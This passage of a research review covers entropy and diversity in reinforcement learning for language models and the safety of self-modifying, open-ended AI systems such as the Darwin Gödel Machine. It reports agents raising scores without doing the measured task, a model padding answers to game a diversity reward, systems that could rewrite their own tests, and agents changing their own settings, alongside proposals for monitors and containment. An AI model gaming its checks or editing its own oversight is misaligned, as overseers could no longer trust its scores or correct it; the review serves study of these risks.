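Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action, and H₀ is the target entropy, a floor that the policy must not fall below. The weight α becomes a Lagrange multiplier, like the price on harm in the worked example. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the function that the algorithm minimises to find it:

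J(α) = E[−α · (log π(a | s) + H₀)]

The average of −log π(a | s) is the policy's entropy H, so J(α) equals α · (H − H₀), and a small step that reduces it is

α ← α − step size · (H − H₀)

The weight therefore rises while entropy is below the target and falls while entropy is above it, so the bonus can't keep pushing the model towards gibberish as a large fixed weight can.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) applied a version of this to language models because tuning a fixed weight is "notoriously brittle". It switches the bonus on and off to hold entropy near a target. This reduced the collapse and was the most flexible of the three methods compared, but the target was itself sensitive and needed careful calibration. Cui and colleagues call the best level of entropy an open question, so the right target is not known in advance. Unlike a fixed weight, though, a target keeps its meaning when the size of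 the rewards changes.

### The exchange of entropy for performance

Cui and colleagues also measured how entropy and performance change together in training without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. They trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. In runs of 2,400 steps, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps. More than 90 per cent of each change had occurred by step 800, a third of the way through.

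Performance R and entropy H followed a simple curve:

R = −a · e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, for example, accuracy is 6 per cent at an entropy of 1, 27 per cent at 0.5 and 38 per cent at 0.1. At zero entropy, accuracy is b − a, or 40 per cent, the highest this curve allows. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps of training predicted the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three different training algorithms gave the same constants, which changed smoothly with the size of the model.

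The curve fits well, but Cui and colleagues don't claim that it is universal, since work with other models or with training data from other sources has found different patterns. The fit also doesn't prove that entropy produces the gains in performance, because both change during training, and some of their own results count against it. A bonus weight of 0.005 kept entropy steady without improving accuracy. A KL penalty towards the original model also kept entropy steady but lowered accuracy, and they note that most recent work leaves such terms out.

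Low entropy is a problem for calibration as well as exploration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the more severely entropy collapsed, the less closely the model's confidence matched how often it was right.

### Restraining a few tokens, or freeing the rare ones

The covariance that drives entropy down comes mostly from a small fraction of tokens. At the first training step of the 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02 per cent. Cui and colleagues therefore restrain only some of the high-covariance tokens. Their first method, Clip-Cov, excludes a few of these tokens from the model's update, about 2 in every 10,000 tokens overall. Their second, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance, which discourages the model from moving away from the version that generated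 the answers.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system for language models, had already found a different cause of collapse. Standard methods limit how much one update can change a token's probability. The training objective gives no extra credit for moving the ratio of new to old probability outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is normally 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore rise only to 0.012 in one update. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the rule doesn't restrict its increase.

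DAPO's remedy, clip-higher, raises only the upper limit. With an upper ε of 0.28, the value Cui and colleagues used when they tested it, the rare token's probability can rise to 0.0128 in one update. If it rose by the maximum every time, it would reach one half after 16 updates instead of 22. DAPO leaves the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero and shrink the range of possible answers.

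Clip-higher only lets a rare token's probability grow faster when the token appears in a good answer, whereas an entropy bonus rewards a token for being rare. DAPO also removes the KL penalty to encourage exploration, as *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes. It skips prompts where the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, since these have no differences to learn from. *BusterX* (2025) reports that DAPO prevented the entropy collapse that occurred with GRPO when training a model to recognise AI-generated videos.

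Cui and colleagues compared the methods on seven sets of mathematics problems, using two sizes of the same model. The figures are average scores in per cent:

| Training method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Once entropy under GRPO had bottomed out, entropy under KL-Cov remained more than ten times as high. The larger model gained most on the hardest problems, and its score on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 16.2 to 30.8. Clip-higher helped early on but later became unstable, and its scores levelled off and declined. The inventors of the two winning methods made this comparison, and it covers only one family of models. Still, it shows that a model can score above the curve if its training preserves entropy in the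 right places.

### When the objective itself prefers a single answer

A model can word the same idea in many ways, so high entropy over tokens doesn't guarantee varied answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whole outcomes and attributes their lack of variety to the objective. A system that maximises expected reward does best by always giving the highest-scoring answer, even if another is almost as good.

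The update behind the covariance formula shows how this happens. Each step adds η times an answer's advantage to its score, so the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities grows by η times the difference in their rewards. If η is 0.1 and the rewards are 1 and 0.9, two answers that start equally likely differ in probability by a factor of 22,000 after a thousand steps. Better exploration only helps the model find the answer with the highest reward. According to the paper, mode collapse, the concentration on a few outcomes, therefore follows from the structure of the objective, and a KL penalty only counteracts it and needs careful tuning.

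The proposed remedy divides each answer's reward by the probability that the model gives that answer. If one answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.8, and another has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.2, the scaled rewards are 1.25 and 4.5, so training favours the second. The scaled rewards are equal when the answers' probabilities are proportional to their original rewards, at about 53 and 47 per cent. A KL penalty can then be used for its usual purpose, which is to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour.

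When a model is trained to produce answers with probability proportional to their reward, poor answers can take up most of the probability if there are many of them and each earns a small reward. If one good answer scores 1 and 10,000 poor ones score 0.01 each, the good answer gets about 1 per cent of the probability. The method therefore suits tasks where a worthless answer scores exactly zero.

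### How alike the answers of different models are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of sameness in whole answers. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as for a slogan or a story idea, and chose 100 for close study. Each of 25 models answered each of these 100 requests 50 times, with sampling settings that allow a good deal of randomness.

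They compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two texts score 1 if their lists point in the same direction and around 0 if they have nothing in common. In 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request, the similarity between the model's 50 answers averaged above 0.8. For answers to unrelated requests, the average was between 0.1 and 0.2.

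Responses from different models were nearly as similar to each other as repeated responses from the same model, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success, and most of the models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it. So asking several models instead of one may add less variety than a user would expect.

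Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a token-sampling method meant to increase variety, with much more randomness. Near-identical answers became rarer, but 61 per cent of pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. They consider such methods part of the solution, but they also want training to preserve variety by default so that users don't have to choose settings.

### What the similarity scores leave open

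Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and a length even when their ideas differ, and this raises their similarity score. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using answers supplied by the original researchers. Pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 or 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, depending on the method used to decide whether two ideas differed. Jiang and colleagues reported 61 per cent, which is two to three times as high, so some sameness remains after this correction, but much less than comparing 0.8 with 0.1 suggests.

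Jiang and colleagues described two visible clusters in models' metaphors about time, one around a river and the other around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the comparison in each answer and found the river in 90 per cent of 2,150 answers from the original study and weaving in only 3 per cent. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, the river appeared in 80 per cent. The effective number of comparisons in the newer answers was 6.2, largely because some models listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, it was 1.9. Schaeffer and colleagues' labelling therefore makes this example look more concentrated than first described, but time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

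Nobody has yet compared these answers with what people would write. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might favour it just as heavily. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from paid volunteers but didn't use it as a baseline, because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

The study also found that changing the prompt changed the measurements considerably. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of how many directions the answers spread in, from 13.8 to 44.8. Among the answers that could be classified, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which may be due to chance. The study didn't test whether the answers were as good as those from the original prompt.

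Neither study establishes why the models are alike. Reinforcement learning, shared training data, and training on text that other models wrote may each contribute.

### Why a KL penalty does not keep answers varied

In principle, the KL penalty should preserve variety, because it charges the trained model for moving away from a reference model that is usually more varied. It even contains an entropy bonus, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows by splitting it into two parts:

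−KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π) + sum over a of π(a) · log π₀(a)

The first part is the entropy of the trained model π, and the second favours options that are likely under the reference model π₀. The paper proves that every option the reference model could choose keeps a probability above zero. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but that probability can be far too small to matter.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what a model would look like if training succeeded perfectly. With reward R(y) for answer y and penalty weight β, the best policy gives y a probability proportional to

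π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

For any two answers, this means

log of their ratio after training = log of their ratio before + (difference in reward) / β

Suppose two answers are equally likely at first and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the better answer ends up about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The worse answer still has a probability above zero, as the theorem implies, but in practice it will never be sampled.

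Imperfect reward models make this worse. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of hundreds of answers and found that reward models agree less with people when answers are of similar quality. Under a weak penalty, a spurious reward difference of 0.1 between two equally good answers is enough to eliminate one of them.

If two answers have equal rewards, as right answers in mathematics do, β drops out and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a common right answer 30 per cent of the time, a rare right answer 2 per cent of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. After perfect training with a small β, the trained model gives the common answer 94 per cent of the time and the rare one 6 per cent. The common answer is still 15 times as likely, whatever the value of β. This explains why training doesn't make a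 rare right answer more likely relative to a common one, but it doesn't explain why a model might stop giving an answer it used to give.

If the reference model gives the better of two answers less often, some value of β makes them equally likely. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the rewards are 0.75 and 1, and the reference model gives the worse answer about 6.7 times as often. The two are equally likely at β = 0.13. At 0.15 the worse answer is slightly more likely, at 0.1 the better one is 1.8 times as likely, and at 0.01 it is ten billion times as likely. Other pairs become equally likely at other values, so a single β can't keep all good answers likely.

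GX-Chen and colleagues show that a penalty using either direction of the KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀) or KL(π₀ ‖ π), can produce varied or similar answers, and that the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards affect variety more than the direction does. Many people attribute lost variety to the direction because the two have different reputations for preserving it.

Their own remedy changes the rewards of answers that score above a threshold. Among these it picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, called the anchor z, and gives every other answer y above the threshold the reward

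R(z) + β · (log π₀(z) − log π₀(y))

With β at 0.1, the rare right answer in the example gets a reward of 1.27 instead of 1, just enough to make it as likely as the common one. Answers below the threshold keep their original reward however unusual they are, so the threshold works like a minimal criterion in novelty search. GX-Chen and colleagues report better and more varied outputs from language models and from models that design molecules.

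The method depends heavily on the test for a good answer. At its optimum, the model gives every answer above the threshold the same probability, so if a faulty checker accepts a thousand nonsensical answers and one correct one, the model will rarely give the correct one.

### Rewarding diversity only together with quality

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that rewards variety directly. DARLING samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses a trained classifier to decide whether the two answers in each pair say essentially the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it. In the paper's example, a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three,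 so its diversity is 2/3. The remaining jokes differ from all the others and score 1.

The method then multiplies this number by the quality score:

reward = quality · diversity

Li and colleagues multiply the quality and diversity scores because the two are on different scales, and if they were added, the model might pursue one at the expense of the other. In a hypothetical example of how adding them can go wrong, someone asks for a present for a friend who likes gardening, and the model produces eight answers. Six suggest pruning shears, one suggests a day at a botanical garden, and one is the phrase "seventeen purple Tuesdays".

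| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning shears (six times) | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| A day at a botanical garden | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| "Seventeen purple Tuesdays" | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

GRPO compares each answer with the group's average. With sums, the average is 0.91. The nonsense answer is above it, so training makes that answer more likely, while the sensible answer, shears, becomes less likely. With products, the average is 0.18, the nonsense answer is the furthest below it, and only the botanical garden is above it.

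Putting the two scores on the same scale can also solve the problem. Subtracting each score's average and then dividing by its standard deviation gives sums of −0.3 for the shears, 2.6 for the botanical garden and −0.9 for the nonsense. This fits the results of Li and colleagues, who found that a sum of rescaled scores did nearly as well as the product on most measures. They prefer multiplication mainly because it needs no rescaling and no weight.

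Multiplying quality by diversity still trades one off against the other. An answer with a quality of 0.5 that differs from all the others gets a higher reward than one with a quality of 0.9 that differs from half of them. Multiplication also works as intended only if quality scores are never negative. Otherwise, a bad answer that scores −1 gets a lower reward the more it differs from the others.

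Li and colleagues trained two open models from Meta on 10,000 requests from real users. A reward model supplied the quality scores. They then compared the results with the original models and with GRPO on quality alone:

| Model | AlpacaEval (% wins) | ArenaHard, creative writing (% wins) | EQ-Bench, creative writing (rating) | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, original | 31.9 | 7.1 | 636 | 5.28 |
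| with GRPO | 48.7 | 61.1 | 659 | 2.08 |
| with DARLING | 55.2 | 68.8 | 905 | 5.49 |
| 70 billion parameters, original | 44.6 | 17.7 | 737 | 2.95 |
| with GRPO | 73.3 | 89.7 | 1,261 | 2.31 |
| with DARLING | 80.4 | 91.2 | 1,531 | 4.26 |

GRPO improved the smaller model's writing but reduced its number of distinct answers by more than half, which is direct evidence that reinforcement learning on quality can narrow the range of a model's answers. DARLING restored that range and raised the quality scores further. When asked four times where to look first for a leather wallet, the larger model originally answered Amazon every time, but after DARLING it named three different brands.

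Some of the improvement in quality came from a change other than the diversity reward. Li and colleagues had also stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation, because the division magnifies small, noisy differences between scores. When they made the same change to plain GRPO, the smaller model's AlpacaEval result rose from 48.7 to 52.6 and its creative writing result from 61.1 to 68.1, close to DARLING's. The number of distinct answers rose only from 2.08 to 2.28, so DARLING's gain in variety does depend on the diversity reward. The quality figures come from other language models acting as judges, and Jiang and colleagues found such judges less reliable on answers that people rate about equally.

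Mathematics allows a firmer test because a program can check the answers. Li and colleagues trained two further models, with 4 and 14 billion parameters, and tested them on four mathematics competitions. They measured how often a single attempt was right and how often at least one of 128 attempts was. Compared with GRPO, DARLING raised the single-attempt rate by 3.5 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger, and the 128-attempt rate by 7.6 and 10.2 points respectively. On the hardest competition, rewarding different solutions helped the smaller model find some that it would otherwise have missed. It found a right answer within 128 attempts for 27 per cent of the problems both before training and after GRPO, and for 39 per cent after DARLING.

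The result depends on how the method measures diversity. In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of word sequences, so that an answer scored highly if few of its four-word sequences appeared in the other answers. They still multiplied this score by quality. In mathematics, the smaller model then scored slightly lower on single attempts than it did with GRPO, at 22.5 per cent against 23.4. It had learned to raise its diversity score by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Wrong answers still received no reward, but adding irrelevant text to a right answer increased its reward.

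## AI systems that invent their own tasks and rewrite their own code

A language model that trains on a fixed set of problems eventually runs out of useful ones. Some researchers have therefore built systems that produce new tasks as they learn, and others have built agents that rewrite their own code. Each system needs a rule for deciding which new tasks or code changes to keep.

### POET: obstacle courses of the right difficulty

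POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), published by Wang and colleagues in 2019, evolves obstacle courses together with simulated agents that learn to cross them, pairing each agent with its own course. Periodically, POET makes small random changes to the courses and tests the current agents on the results. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for them, and among the courses that pass, it prefers those unlike the ones it already has. The difficulty test limits the reward for novelty, as a minimal criterion does in novelty search.

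The test might accept only courses on which the best current agent gets between 20 and 80 per cent of the way. As the agents improve, old courses become too easy and some that were too hard fall within the range, so the accepted courses get harder even though the limits stay the same. If the designer narrowed the range to 49 to 51 per cent, hardly any random change would produce an acceptable course, and the search would stall. With no limit on difficulty, the collection could fill up with walls that no agent can climb, and the agents would learn nothing from them.

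POET also moves agents from one course to another. According to Hughes and colleagues, these transfers let agents eventually solve courses that an agent trained on them directly could not. They also point out that POET can only build courses from a fixed list of features, so it will produce nothing new once its agents can cross every terrain on that list.

### OMNI: tasks that people would find interesting

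A difficulty test can't distinguish an important new task from a trivial variation. If a household robot has 50 objects and 40 places to put them, a program can generate 2,000 tasks of the form "put the cup on the shelf". Many may be hard enough to pass the test, but after the first few dozen, the robot will learn little from most of them.

OMNI (open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness), which Jenny Zhang and others proposed in 2023, uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting. A task counts as worthwhile only if the model predicts that people would see it as more than a variation on what the agent can already do. Hughes and colleagues think this can work because human discoverers rely on a lot of background knowledge about what is worth trying, and a model trained on human writing has picked up some of it.

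The search then depends on what the model favors. Sheth and colleagues warn that such a model may represent human values poorly, and that the search may produce things that are new but uninformative, misleading or repetitive. Switching to another company's model might not help much, because different models give similar answers to open-ended requests.

A model that has learned prevailing opinion may also reject an idea whose value few people have recognised. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* notes that the AI research community was unsure for many years whether deep neural networks had much potential. Interesting tasks can also be dangerous, such as finding a new way to pick locks, so a system that filters tasks for interest needs a separate filter for harm.

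### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an archive of agents that edit themselves

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files, and repeats four steps:

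1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its test score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The program tests the resulting agent on programming tasks, ten at first and more if it does well.
4. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

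The language model itself never changes. The agents rewrite only the tools, instructions and procedures around it.

This system encourages new directions without measuring novelty. It keeps every working agent, even a poor one, and favours parents with few offspring. In a simplified version of the rule, an agent's chance of becoming a parent might be proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of offspring. An agent that solves 50 per cent of tasks and has four offspring would get a weight of 10, while one that solves 30 per cent and has none would get 30, so the system would choose the weaker agent three times as often.

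After 80 rounds, the best agents solved far more tasks than the first agent. The table also shows their results with other language models and on tests not used to select them. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (repairs to existing Python software) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot (tasks in several programming languages) | 14.2 | 30.7 |
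| SWE-bench, with the model changed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, with the model changed to o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, using the best agent from the SWE-bench run | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, using the best agent from the Polyglot run | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The improvements included editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. At two points in the SWE-bench run, an ancestor of the winning agent scored lower than its parent. A version of the system without the archive did worse, because after a bad change it had no earlier agent to return to. A version in which the first agent made all the changes improved early and then levelled off.

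The agents edited their own code using a model from 2024, so their scores indicate little about what coding agents can do now. Gains on one test carried over to the other, which is better evidence that the changes were useful, though the effect was small in one direction.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and little network access. Agents could change only their own Python code. The researchers monitored the changes, kept a full record of which agent descended from which, and did not use any of the agents on real software. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour, but in a side experiment one agent raised its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

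These constraints limit the means of pursuing the objective, which the objective itself doesn't do. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify a fault that the score doesn't penalise. They suggest including a part that the system can't modify and that can halt the rest. In this version, the agents already couldn't alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

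### Successors that leave less of the system fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine also used a fixed procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that modifies the whole program, including itself.

Besides coding, they tried it on predicting whether conferences had accepted a research paper and on writing a reward function to train a simulated four-legged robot. The robot test used a different movement from the one used during the search. The table gives median test scores over five runs.

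| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to each job by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed modifying part | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The first agent scored zero on paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the early gain came from learning the format. The lead over the hand-adapted version is not statistically significant. On coding, hyperagents did about as well as the original system, reaching 26.7 per cent on Polyglot. These results support the limited claim that a system can find improvements for itself that previously required an engineer to adapt it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not shown unbounded or accelerating improvement.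 The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents stayed fixed.

In preliminary experiments, the system could also improve its own rule for choosing parents. A fully self-modifying system could rewrite its tests too. That would remove the main external check on its progress, since an agent could then raise its score by making the tests easier.

Other successors change how the search chooses and uses parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates agents by all their descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, which picks two parents at a time and pools what they have learned. It chooses them by a score that combines performance with novelty, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine has no explicit novelty term. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several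 agents' attempts at the same task before proposing a change, instead of learning from one agent's latest failure.

### Control against creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman wrote *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* in 2020, before any of the self-editing coding agents. They argue that open-ended search is harder to control than ordinary training because the designer influences it less directly. They distinguish between the designer's ideal objective, the explicit incentives that drive the search, and the agent incentives, which are whatever the resulting agents pursue.

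In ordinary training, designers usually reward the result they want, such as accuracy in a classifier. In an open-ended search, the reward is based on a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to an economic regulator or a research funder.

The main example is biological evolution, treated as if its purpose had been to produce a beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, not intelligence, but it produced human beings. Humans pursue food, sex and other things that helped their ancestors reproduce, but they now use birth control.

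AI safety researchers usually treat such a gap between the training signal and the agent's goals as a failure. But Ecoffet and colleagues point out that much of what people value, including justice, love and art, exists because people stopped living only to reproduce. A designer of open-ended search might therefore want agents to develop goals beyond those they were originally rewarded for pursuing.

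An agent that can revise its goals could outgrow its original ones in any direction. People naturally approve of how human values turned out, because they judge the result by those same values. Judged by reproductive success, which evolution selects for, the result might look worse. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest asking how likely evolution was to produce something like human morality, and whether there are moral truths that any rational agent would recognise. If there are none, an agent's freedom to revise its goals gives people little reassurance.

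The evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment produced tame foxes in 30 generations. But an attempt to breed bees that made more honey led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused severe ecological damage without solving the intended problem. Part of the difference may be that the fox breeders could inspect every generation and choose the next parents, while nobody could recapture the toads after their release. If so, these examples are a reason to keep an open-ended search enclosed and check each generation before it reproduces.

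Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations and instead propose experiments. Researchers could run a search for a while, copy its state several times, and continue each copy with different random choices to see how much the results differ. If the results were similar, designers could predict more about what a search will produce.

In another test, novelty search would have to find as many ways of moving as possible without ever trying one that crashes the robot into a wall. This is harder than rejecting bad results afterwards, because a search normally identifies bad behaviours by trying them. A crash in simulation does no physical damage, but a behaviour that works in simulation may still fail in the real world, where conditions differ.

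### Safety certificates that expire

Sheth and colleagues put the problem in terms of time. An inspector examines what a system has produced so far and estimates the harm that an artifact A would do:

R(t, A) = E[harm of A, given what the inspector knows at time t]

The artifact is acceptable if this is no more than a threshold ε. The certificate fails if an artifact A₁ passes and a later, more novel artifact A₂ does not:

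R(t, A₁) ≤ ε, but R(t, A₂) > ε

They give a matching formula for alignment, with the artifact's distance from human values in place of its harm.

The formula is too weak to support the argument. An ordinary chatbot that gives a harmless answer today and a harmful one tomorrow also satisfies it, without being open-ended. Both estimates also use what the inspector knows at the same time t, so he already expects the later artifact to be too dangerous. Sheth and colleagues' argument about unpredictability concerns the more worrying case, where he expects the artifact to be safe and is wrong, but the formula doesn't describe that case.

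Random sampling is a weaker safety check on an open-ended system. Suppose an inspector examines 300 artifacts at random and finds none harmful. If 1 per cent or more of the system's artifacts were harmful, he would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of this result. He can therefore be fairly confident that the next artifact will be harmless, as long as the system keeps producing the same kinds of thing. He can infer much less from the sample if the system's purpose is to produce different kinds.

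Inspectors therefore have to keep checking these systems as they change. Sheth and colleagues call for safety tests that change along with the system, and for attempts to provoke failures in the whole process instead of in one finished model. The amount of review work depends on how much the system produces. Human reviewers could check the eighty agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced in two weeks. But FunSearch, which evolves programs that solve mathematical problems, took about a million iterations to discover one new method for packing items into bins. At a minute per iteration, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to review them all.

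Sheth and colleagues also cite second-hand reports of OpenClaw agents that lost a safety instruction or changed their own settings. They present these agents as precursors of open-ended systems. Even if the reports are accurate, they are more about the reliability of long-running agents than about the effects of rewarding novelty.

### Boundaries, budgets and written rules

Sheth and colleagues argue that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must make the third worse. They don't prove this, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is a partial counterexample. Its archive improves the search by keeping agents that look unpromising but later prove useful, and it also gives reviewers a record for tracing faults and returning to an earlier version. It remains plausible that nobody can maximise all three at once, so a designer has to choose limits.

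One proposal is to make the novelty score depend on how close an artifact is to a safety boundary. Sheth and colleagues give no formula, but a designer might multiply an artifact's novelty by its distance from the boundary, counting distances above 1 as 1. An artifact with a novelty of 8 at a distance of 0.5 would then score 4, while one with a novelty of 5 at a distance of 1 or more would score 5. But if novelty has no maximum, an artifact with a novelty of 100 at a distance of 0.1 would score 10, higher than either. The score can therefore still reward artifacts very near the boundary, and a mistake of 0.1 in locating the boundary could mean that such an artifact has already reached it.

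A stricter version allows only artifacts within a fixed distance of behaviour already known to be safe. If the list of safe behaviour never grows, the search eventually uses up the permitted region and stops finding anything new. If every artifact that passes joins the list, the region grows with the search, and a series of short steps can lead arbitrarily far from the original list. The inspector then has to judge each step correctly, because any unsafe artifact passed by mistake becomes a starting point for more steps.

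If a designer can describe the system mathematically, safe exploration methods can estimate the risk of an untried action from the results of similar ones, and reject the action if the estimate is too uncertain. This assumes that similar actions are similarly safe. That assumption often fails for code, since changing one character can turn a command that lists files into one that deletes them.

Another proposal is a budget for novelty or complexity, which caps how much each artifact may differ from the last or how complicated it may be. This would give people time to understand one change before the next arrives, but it would not cap the total change over many steps. With a budget of 1 unit per step, a system that moves in random directions on a flat surface will typically be about 32 units from its start after 1,000 steps. Rewarding a system for getting away from everything in its archive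 favors moving steadily outward, which could take it up to 1,000 units away.

The budget also needs a unit, and the number of lines changed is a poor measure of a change's effect. In the SWE-bench run, one small edit let agents replace a chosen piece of text in a file instead of overwriting the file. Zhang and colleagues identify it as a key innovation that many later agents built on, but a budget in lines of code would have treated it much like any other small edit. A budget based on consequences would be more useful, though someone would have to predict the consequences of each change.

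Sheth and colleagues leave open who would set the budget. A developer racing competitors has a reason to make it generous, while an outside regulator may not know enough about the system to choose a sensible number. The budget could be based on how many changes reviewers can properly examine. If a team can examine ten a week, the system could wait for approval after every ten. That would be far too slow for a search that needs a million attempts, unless people reviewed only the few artifacts that were about to leave the simulation.

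The remaining proposal is to write rules, such as a ban on helping to make weapons, and have a language model judge whether each artifact complies. Rules can cover cases that no numerical boundary describes, and a model can review far more artifacts than people can. Sheth and colleagues cite evidence that models apply such rules better after reasoning at length, but accept that no list of rules will cover everything.

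It is harder to establish whether the judge can still assess what the system produces. If the system is open-ended relative to the judge, its artifacts will keep getting harder for an unchanging judge to predict. The judge can still be useful, because recognising a violation can be easier than predicting an invention. For example, someone who couldn't have written a program may still see that it sends passwords to a stranger. But harm is harder to recognise when it involves a concept the judge lacks.

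Selection makes the judge's mistakes more serious. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one in a thousand harmful artifacts. If a search tries 10,000 harmful artifacts, about ten will pass, and these can become parents. Their offspring may inherit the features that got them approved, so the judge's error rate on them could be much higher.

Sheth and colleagues propose overseers that keep learning alongside the system and might themselves be open-ended. Such an overseer would be less likely to fall behind, but a certification of its own safety could also become outdated as it learns. They also suggest a hierarchy in which lightweight monitors screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable supervisors, while people decide what counts as safe. This saves effort, but cases the monitors miss never reach the supervisors.

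### Why some researchers want to build them anyway

Hughes and colleagues think open-ended systems are worth building despite serious risks. They expect large gains in science and technology, and they also think these systems could help with safety. Since nobody can foresee every problem that superhuman AI will cause, people will need a steady supply of new solutions, much as societies have developed new laws and institutions to govern increasingly capable people. They hope for a combined system of people and AI that becomes safer by adapting to its failures.

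This works only if people can survive the failures and learn from them. They can do so when a faulty program runs in a sandbox, but may not be able to after a pathogen is released. As Cohen and colleagues showed in their work on exploring agents, an agent that has destroyed itself can't use what it learned. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that stay contained while people learn how they fail.

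Hughes and colleagues treat human understanding as a minimum requirement. If people can no longer follow what a system produces, they can't learn from it, and by their definition the system is no longer open-ended from a human point of view. Safety and open-endedness therefore both depend on human understanding. But a system people can't understand can still go on producing artifacts and acting on them.

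They would prefer systems that explain their discoveries or aim to teach them to people, so that people stay informed. Their example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is partly encouraging. People improved their results against it by studying its play, but it kept finding strategies that beat them. Go also has fixed rules that people invented, and losing a game does no damage. People's understanding may lag much further behind in biology or software, where a delay could be harmful.

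People would also have to guide the search. Hughes and colleagues want systems to point out unexpected and important results, because users can't ask about things they haven't thought of. They consider it an open problem to direct such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended. They add that systems that behave well individually could still cause trouble together, and that governments would need to adapt quickly to inventions nobody planned for.

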